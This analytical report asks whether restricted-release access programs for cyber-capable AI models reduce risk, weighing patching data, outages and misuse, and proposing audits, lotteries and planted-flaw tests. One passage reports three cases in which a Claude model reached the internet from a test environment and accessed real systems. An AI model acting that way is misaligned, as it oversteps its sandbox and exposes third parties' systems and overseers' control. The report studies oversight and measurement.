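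Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. It counts each affected machine separately, so one flaw on 500 machines is 500 instances. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, but the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days because an organization may repair half its machines in the first week and take months to reach the last one.

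The number of instances rose from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025. Based on these figures, organizations closed about 343 million instances within 28 days in 2025, compared with 216 million in 2024. They closed nearly 60% more but still left a larger share open after 28 days. Some of the growth may come from Qualys gaining customers. The company also sells automated repair, so it has an interest in concluding that people can't keep up. But if staff time is the limit, programs that find more flaws could lengthen these delays at first, even while they make the software better.

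### Breaches

| Source | Cases | Share that began with an exploited vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verizon | Year to October 2025 | 31% (20% a year earlier) |
| Mandiant | 2025 | 32% |
| Rapid7 | First quarter of 2026 | 38% |

Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches and calculated its percentage from those with a known entry point. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that exploitation had overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the annual report's 19 years. In Kutscher's data, exploitation had already been the most common entry point for six consecutive years. The security company Rapid7 (2026) took its figure from its own incident response customers, so the three percentages don't form a trend.

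An attack method's share of intrusions can also rise because other methods have become less common. In Mandiant's cases, email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025. Counts of ransomware victims can mislead in a different way, since criminals repost old breaches and invent new ones, as Verizon's researchers complained.

### Why no change can be assigned to verified access

The programs are too new for the half-year figures to show their effect on exploitation. Glasswing began 84 days before those figures closed at the end of June, so even a CVE published on its first day was only four days past VulnCheck's 80-day median. Garrity thinks it is too early to tell whether exploitation will rise with the number of CVEs, because attacks often come months or years after publication.

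The programs' effect could also be too small to detect. If they had prevented attacks on 20 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck would have counted 495 exploited vulnerabilities instead of 515, a difference of about 4%. The half-year count had already risen by about 4% and then 10% in the two most recent periods, so nobody could have identified the programs' effect.

Attackers also use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals who used Claude in cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. If AI helped defenders close 50 flaws and attackers exploit 50 others, the total would not change. Public incident data can't easily separate these effects. In a June analysis, Anthropic pointed out that MITRE's ATT&CK framework, the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, didn't yet include many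 of the ways the most dangerous groups use AI, such as letting a model run several stages of an attack in sequence.

Federal patching rules changed at the same time. A 2026 CISA directive, BOD 26-04, requires US federal agencies to patch the riskiest flaws in as little as three days. If agencies patch faster next year, the directive will be a more obvious cause than their access to Daybreak Blue.

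Approved users are a small share of defenders. OpenAI has approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, and Glasswing has about 200 members, while Anthropic has referred to "millions of organizations and developers who are vulnerable to cyberattacks". Their work can protect many more organizations, because some members write software that almost everyone uses. Microsoft alone fixed more than 5,100 flaws in 2026 by November. But its customers still have to install those fixes, and Verizon's data show that many organizations are slow to do so.

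It is unclear which way the figures should move if verified access works. A successful program would raise the number of CVEs and add to the patching load, and both changes would look like deterioration. It should lower the number of exploited flaws, but that number would also fall in a year when attackers were less active.

Anthropic had partners' accounts as well as public data when it wrote on 8 October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The admission is believable because companies rarely play down their own results. But the same post launched new programs and gave the unfinished work as the reason for them. The statement is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show whether Glasswing reduced risk a little or not at all.

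### Outages from hurried patching

A patch can break the system it was meant to protect. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

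Only the NSA outage has a public link to urgent security work. In October, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which led to calls for immediate updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said the network had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance", which could describe the same work.

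The evidence for Microsoft is weaker. The company partly blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun to install over the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage. It didn't explain what the fix was for, so the fix may have had nothing to do with security. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also mention limited outages and delays elsewhere from the PHP work.

These outages are a harm of verified access if an approved user found the PHP flaws, but of AI-assisted discovery in general if someone found them with a public model. The same uncertainty applies to a Java flaw that the startup Calif found with AI. On 17 November, US authorities urged organizations to install Oracle's patch for that flaw.

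The link between verified access and pressure to patch is clearer inside Microsoft. ProPublica, whose story appears in Techdirt's *bug patching* archive, viewed a recording of a mid-May meeting there. According to one slide, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, a document-sharing product, in April alone. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" because the model was finding bugs faster than they could fix them.

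SharePoint is also a product where a program might prevent real attacks. Four of the ten flaws that attackers targeted most routinely in 2025 were in SharePoint, according to *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. The story shows that a large company with early access can come under the kind of pressure that leads to skipped tests, though it doesn't establish that any hurried fix failed.

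### Attacks that start from a patch

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch, work out what changed and attack machines that don't have the fix. In the article on SharePoint's year, Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck warned that defenders should expect attackers to reverse-engineer patches "in short order". Verizon claims AI has cut the time to exploit known vulnerabilities from months to hours, but doesn't give a measured distribution of times alongside that headline.

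About 77% of the exploited flaws in Garrity's half-year count had no known attack until after publication. This is an upper limit on how often patches or advisories helped attackers, because some attackers may have found the flaw themselves or used it before publication without anyone noticing.

The number of public exploits is an even poorer measure. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs with 2025 identifiers. The share of new CVEs with an exploit in the same year grew, but much of the growth came from AI-written code, some of which didn't work.

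Quick installation will matter more from January 2027, when Anthropic starts publishing technical details 30 days after a patch. In Qualys's data on flaws that attackers were known to be using, about a third of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. The listing may come before or after the patch, so the comparison is rough. Organizations have less reason to hurry with other flaws, so the share still open when Anthropic publishes could well be higher than a third.

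### Misuse by approved users

There seems to be no public case of an approved user attacking someone else's systems with a restricted-release model. The best evidence is Anthropic's September misuse report, which covers operations the company disrupted over about eight months. Attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities, none of the operations involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

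Only approved users could prompt the Mythos models directly, so this is mildly reassuring about Glasswing. It is less informative about the Cyber Verification Program, because its users also work with Opus, and a list of models doesn't show whether any of the Opus cases came from an approved account. Anthropic also chose notable, new cases and warned that they aren't typical, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The cases also exclude any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

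A model with fewer safeguards can also cause harm without a malicious user. A post listed on Anthropic's *Security* page in July describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Some of these incidents happened in other organizations' test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes what the company now asks of every outside organization that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. The testers were not in an access program, but Red Team Access customers also run a model with fewer blocks, often against live networks.

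OpenAI publishes case studies of misuse too. Neither company seems to have published how many approved accounts it has investigated or suspended, or how many it found were being used to attack someone. Both could publish these numbers without helping attackers.

If none of 200 Glasswing members had misused the model, the true misuse rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per member at the 95% confidence limit. With no known cases among OpenAI's 2,000 organizations and workspaces, the limit would be about 0.15%, provided the company had detected every case.

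## What independent data would show net benefit

One way to express a program's net defensive benefit is as a sum over the flaws it finds:

B = Σ h × (q − r) − C

For each flaw, h is the harm an attack through it would do, q is the chance of an attack without the program, and r is the chance with it. C is the total loss from misuse by approved users, time spent sorting reports, patches that break something, and attacks that start from a published fix. Because C already includes attacks that start from a published fix, r excludes them.

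### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a program finds 1,000 flaws. If nobody fixed them, attackers would use 2% within a year, and each one used would do $2 million of damage. The harm at stake is 1,000 × 2% × $2 million, or $40 million.

Let f be the share of flaws for which the program gets a fix installed before an attack, and s the share that other defenders would have fixed in time anyway. If the two are independent, q is 2% × (1 − s), and r is 2% × (1 − s) × (1 − f). The program therefore prevents $40 million × f × (1 − s) of harm.

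Suppose C is $10 million: $1 million for misuse, $2 million for sorting reports, $3 million for faulty patches and $4 million for attacks that start from fixes. The sorting figure has some basis. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of the economics of finding bugs with AI, calculated that Mozilla had accepted 22 of the 112 reports from the Opus 4.6 scan as vulnerabilities. At that rate, 1,000 flaws would require about 5,100 reports. Reviewing each for two hours at $200 an hour, within the study's assumed ranges, would cost about $2 million.

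The table shows the net benefit in millions of dollars.

| Share the program gets fixed (f) | Others would have fixed 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −2.0 | −3.6 | −6.0 | −8.4 |
| 50% | +10.0 | +6.0 | 0.0 | −6.0 |
| 80% | +22.0 | +15.6 | +6.0 | −3.6 |

The program breaks even when f × (1 − s) is 25%. If it gets half the flaws fixed, it gains $6 million when others would have fixed a fifth of those anyway, and loses $6 million when others would have fixed four fifths. The number of flaws found is 1,000 in every cell. In practice C would also rise with f, because attackers can study each published patch.

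Real flaws also vary far more than these. If the table included a flaw in a popular server product that would cause $1 billion of damage, and the program cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 2%, the benefit from that flaw alone would be $80 million, more than three times the best result in the table. A program's benefit may therefore depend mostly on a few of its finds, which totals and averages would hide.

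### What is public for each term

| Term | Public data | Missing data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h, harm per flaw | Severity ratings | The number of exposed machines and the cost of an attack |
| q, chance of attack without the program | The share of published flaws that attackers use, and rediscovery estimates from 2017 | Current rediscovery rates |
| r, chance of attack with the program | Open-source patches, and installation delays for flaws already under attack | Members' fixes, and how many users installed them |
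| C, misuse | Anthropic's accounts of operations it disrupted | The number of approved accounts suspended or caught attacking |
| C, sorting reports | Maintainers' descriptions of their workload | Hours spent |
| C, faulty patches | A test on six flaws, and anecdotes | The failure rate of patches that users installed |
| C, attacks that start from fixes | An upper limit from the timing of attacks | Attacks traced to a particular patch |

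The largest gap is in h, because a severity rating doesn't measure how many machines have the flaw or what those machines do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of when developers should hold back open-weight models, has a related gap, since its unmeasured quantities include how often access to an AI model leads to validated, installed protection. The paper also notes that an AI model may write a patch that never ships.

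### A common report from each developer

The developers and their customers already have many of the missing numbers. Pesoli and colleagues proposed 16 fields that every report on an AI search for vulnerabilities should include. They include the number of candidates before and after removing duplicates, the number accepted, the hours that reviewers and maintainers spent, and the cost of failed runs. Pesoli and colleagues argue that a developer can publish totals for a whole search without revealing exploit details or private prompts.

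Their list describes a single search, so it has no fields for users, and it asks whether a flaw has a patch but not when the patch came out. A report on an access program would need at least the following each quarter:

| Item | How to count it |
| --- | --- |
| Enrolled users | People and organizations separately, for each tier |
| Active users | Those who did security work with the model during the quarter |
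| Refused and revoked users | Rejected applications and withdrawn approvals, with the reason |
| Findings | Candidate, validated, reported and fixed, grouped by the month the model found them |
| Time to fix | The share fixed within 30, 90 and 180 days of the report |
| Duplicates | The developer's own repeats, separate from flaws that somebody else found independently |
| Misuse | Approved accounts investigated, suspended and found to have attacked someone |

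Grouping findings by month keeps a large batch of new reports from lowering the fix rate of old ones. Time to fix has to include flaws that are still open. If makers fix four of ten flaws within 14 days and the other six are still open after 100 days, the average time to fix for the four is at most 14 days, but the median for all ten is over 100 days.

OpenAI should be able to fill in the rows on users and misuse. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), its April plan for giving defenders access, lists identity checks, legal attestations, abuse reporting and monitoring, and describes moving users to a lower tier or removing their access when the company detects abuse. Each of these steps would normally leave a record. The plan also proposes that AI developers share abuse patterns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum could also agree on common definitions for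 the report.

The rows on findings are harder to fill in, because members know what happened to the flaws they found and the developer often doesn't. Anthropic has published no total for fixes from its voluntary survey. A developer could instead require a short quarterly report from anyone who accepts free credits.

### Outside review of a random sample

A common report would still rest on each developer's own judgments. An outside body could check them as follows:

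1. The developer publishes a hash of every candidate, so it can't drop any of them later without leaving a gap.
2. The outside body picks 400 at random, using a number that nobody could have known when the developer published the hashes.
3. Reviewers who can't see the model's severity rating try to reproduce each flaw and check whether anyone had already reported it.
4. The software's maintainer decides which of the reproduced flaws are vulnerabilities and which are ordinary bugs.
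5. The outside body publishes the shares.

If 60% of the 400 candidates turned out to be real, the true share would probably be between 55% and 65%. That would mean roughly 17,400 to 20,500 real flaws among the 31,590 candidates in Anthropic's open-source scan that no outside firm had reviewed by 2 November. At the pace of Anthropic's firms this autumn, 400 reviews would take about 20 days. With the hours and wages Pesoli and colleagues assumed, they would cost between $20,000 and $200,000.

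Critical flaws matter most to the sum, but a simple random sample would contain few of them. The outside body should sample them more heavily, then adjust the totals to correct for this. To check flaws in members' private code, an auditor would have to work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement.

Outside reviewers would also need better terms than AI evaluators usually get. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators often receive limited access, information they can't verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work.

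The review would give outsiders the details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic already accepts this risk with the six firms that check its findings.

### A lottery for subsidized places

A random sample can show whether the flaws are real, but it can't show whether organizations with access are safer than they would have been without it. For that, some eligible applicants have to wait. A trial could work like this:

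1. The developer checks applicants as it does now and lists everyone who qualifies.
2. An outside researcher records how quickly each organization has been fixing known-exploited flaws on machines visible from the internet.
3. A random draw among organizations of similar size and sector gives half of them access now and the rest access six months later.
4. A third group, if there are enough applicants, gets the same training and credits for an ordinary public model.
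5. The researcher compares the groups as drawn, including organizations that got access and never used it.

The third group would show whether any benefit came from verified access or from training and money.

OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy would be a good setting for a random draw. OpenAI doesn't promise a place or a date in its application form, so a draw would break no commitment. Its MS-ISAC pilot will start with one group, and MS-ISAC serves thousands of organizations, so someone has to choose who goes first. But OpenAI wants recipients to use the credits by early March 2027, which leaves about three months.

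OpenAI can no longer use a lottery to decide which US government bodies get basic access, because it has promised Daybreak Blue to every verified one at half the standard price. It could still use a lottery to decide which of them get hands-on help first.

A trial should measure how quickly organizations patch vulnerabilities, because serious breaches are too rare to use as the outcome. If 5% of organizations had a serious breach each year and the program cut this to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 organizations in each group, or 13,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September.

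A trial that measured patching could be much smaller. The organizations in Verizon's data fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's known-exploited list. If the standard deviation of that share across organizations is 25 percentage points, which is a guess, about 100 organizations in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 36%.

The main weakness of such a trial is that it would miss the benefit that comes through software makers. When Microsoft uses a restricted-release model to find and fix a flaw, organizations in both groups get the patch. The trial would measure how much access helps a water utility or a community bank, and that effect could be very small even if the programs as a whole prevent many attacks.

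Delaying access could also do harm. After recent attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. Applicants facing emergencies like that should bypass the draw. For other applicants, a draw is fair only if more of them qualify than the developer can help at once.

A list of utilities still waiting for help would be useful to an attacker, so the researcher would have to keep participants' names private and publish only averages for each group.

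### The same code searched by two models

Comparing a restricted-release model with other models would measure how many flaws defenders would have missed without it. The comparison needs code whose flaws nobody knows yet. Pesoli and colleagues suggest measuring how long a system takes to make its first useful finding on a fixed budget.

1. Researchers choose perhaps 40 open-source projects whose maintainers agree to take part, and save a copy of the current code of each.
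2. They search every project once with the restricted model and twice with a public one, using the same harness and budget each time.
3. They merge the three lists and remove anything that identifies the model.
4. Reviewers and maintainers judge the merged list and record their hours.
5. The researchers count the vulnerabilities that only the restricted model found, along with each model's false alarms.

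The second public search is needed because some flaws turn up only on a repeat attempt, whichever model is used. Researchers should count each refusal by the public model as a failure and also record it separately, because fewer refusals are part of what verified access offers.

To test repairs, the researchers would need pairs of similar projects, because maintainers fix each flaw only once, so a single project can't serve as its own comparison. They would send the restricted model's findings to one project in each pair and the public model's findings to the other, then compare how many flaws each project had fixed after 90 days.

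The searches would cost little compared with the $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing. Pesoli and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of under $20,000 for a campaign of a thousand runs that led to several dozen findings, including its best-known OpenBSD flaw. At that price, three campaigns on each of 40 projects would cost under $2.4 million. Reviewing the results could cost more than running the searches.

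This design would measure discovery, but attackers might never have found a flaw that only the restricted model can find. The result would also be out of date within months. The reviewers would hold a list of unpatched flaws, so the researchers should publish the counts first and the details once the maintainers have patched them.

### Planted flaws

Researchers can measure how many flaws everybody missed if they plant the flaws themselves. Neither a lottery nor a comparison of models can show this.

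1. Engineers who will not take part in the search add, say, 50 flaws to a private copy of a program, modelled on flaws from other software.
2. Two security teams of similar skill search the copy, one with verified access and one with a public model.
3. The researchers count how many planted flaws each team found and how long it took.
4. Each team writes patches, and the engineers check them against the known correct fix.

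Suppose a team finds 30 of the 50 planted flaws and 90 real ones. If the real flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones, the team found about 60% of them, so the program had about 150 real flaws and about 60 remain. The same copy of the program could show whether engineers become careless after a clean scan, much as Bono tested email analysts by planting wrong verdicts.

The weakness of planted flaws is that they may be unrealistic. Inserted code may look out of place to a model or differ visibly from a public version of the same program. Restoring flaws that the maker fixed years ago would be more realistic, but the model may have seen those fixes in training. Secrecy is a much smaller problem here because the planted flaws never reach a customer, as long as the engineers keep the copy separate from the real product. The teams would still find some real flaws, which they would have to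 report in the usual way.

### Who could collect the data

In the United States, the most obvious body to collect this data is Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI. President Trump ordered its creation in June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order puts the Treasury in charge, working with CISA and other agencies. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but did not say how many.

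Gold Eagle could measure the current rediscovery rate, which no developer can measure alone. CISA says the clearinghouse's work includes removing duplicates, and if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all submitted their findings, the duplicates between them would give that rate. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the government should set a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Her argument about the clearinghouse applies equally to the access programs.

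Its coverage will probably be poor, though, because participation is voluntary, and Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, expects most finders to keep reporting to the software's maker first. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have each started a coordination project, so duplicate reports could easily end up in different databases. The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* adds that the government doesn't appear able to make a company fix anything.

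CISA has the right records, because it keeps a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and already coordinates disclosure, but its political position is weaker. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency received Mythos Preview in June, but that the White House had not set clear rules for using it. In October Trump announced a task force on AI's security risks, and *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no role in it for CISA.

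CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are better suited to running the comparison of models and the planted-flaw test. Both have already evaluated the cyber skills of new models, but they depend on the developers for access, which limits how critical they can be. The order's evaluation of models won't fill the gap in public data, because the process is classified and the director of the NSA makes the decisions.

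The order provides for a voluntary framework under which developers and the government choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to the most capable models. If more organizations qualify than there are places, developers and the government could assign some of the places by lottery.

The CVE Program could make the easiest improvement by adding fields to its records for the model's version and the terms of access, and requiring them in its trial that lets AI companies assign CVE numbers. This would cover only published flaws, and many numbering authorities would probably leave the new fields empty, as they do with credits. The program's future has also been uncertain. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law after a contracting failure in 2025.

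Others have argued that governments should do more than collect data. The think tank IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* describes developers' programs as limited in scope and in their view of threats, and argues that the government is best placed to help defenders use the models. Lawfare criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for having no concrete strategy for what should follow access. If the government paid to help defenders use the models, it could also ask them to report their results.

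### Existing legal duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law most likely to produce useful data. Under the timetable the EU adopted, makers of software and connected devices have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The reports go to a national response centre and to ENISA, which could eventually compare exploited flaws in Glasswing members' products with those in similar products. But makers don't have to report flaws that nobody has exploited, which are nearly all of those the programs find, or say how they found the flaws they do report.

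American state laws would provide less data. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws focus on severe harm, so a break-in by an approved tester at one company would probably fall below the threshold. Neither law requires developers to report how many users they have or how many flaws have been fixed.

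Illinois may produce slightly better data, because its law requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If a developer's framework relies on verifying users as a safeguard, an auditor could check how many people the company refused or removed, but the public might not see those numbers.

Legislation can also discourage the people who have the data from sharing it. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI and found that none would legally protect researchers who use AI. One Michigan bill treats a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk that developers must plan for. Testers who aren't sure how a prosecutor or an AI company would see their work have a reason not to describe it.

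The federal order rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, so any data developers give the government under it will be voluntary. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration in October for mandatory standards and independent testing. Tests of a model's abilities would not show whether its approved users had fixed anything.

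### Cost and confidentiality

Developers would have little extra work, since most of the common report only requires counting records they already keep. People who check flaws would have much more. Moussouris warned that the CERT Coordination Center, the Carnegie Mellon group that reviews Gold Eagle's reports, has too few analysts for a program of that size. Open-source maintainers often do the same work unpaid. A study that sends them hundreds of extra reports should pay for their time.

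Some experts doubt that the government should spend any money here. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was "doing a great job". The private sector hasn't published the figures needed to check his claim.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A single database of unpatched flaws would attract criminals and foreign governments, and Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot". The studies described here don't need such a database. A central body could hold only counts and hashes, while the details stay with the finder and the software's maker. It could also withhold figures for any group of fewer than ten organizations, so nobody could work out which utility had the open flaws.

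Companies also fear lawsuits and regulators. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, chief information security officer at Keeper Security, says firms may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet unless they have better legal protection. The main US protection for sharing threat information is a 2015 law that was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide to Gold Eagle. Sending totals to a researcher under contract would carry less legal risk than describing each flaw.

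Flaws also need to stay secret for only a limited time. From January 2027, a severe flaw that Anthropic reports on 1 January and the maker patches 30 days later should be public in full by early March. Anthropic allows longer for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. For most other flaws, a quarterly report published after a three-month delay would give attackers very little they couldn't already look up.
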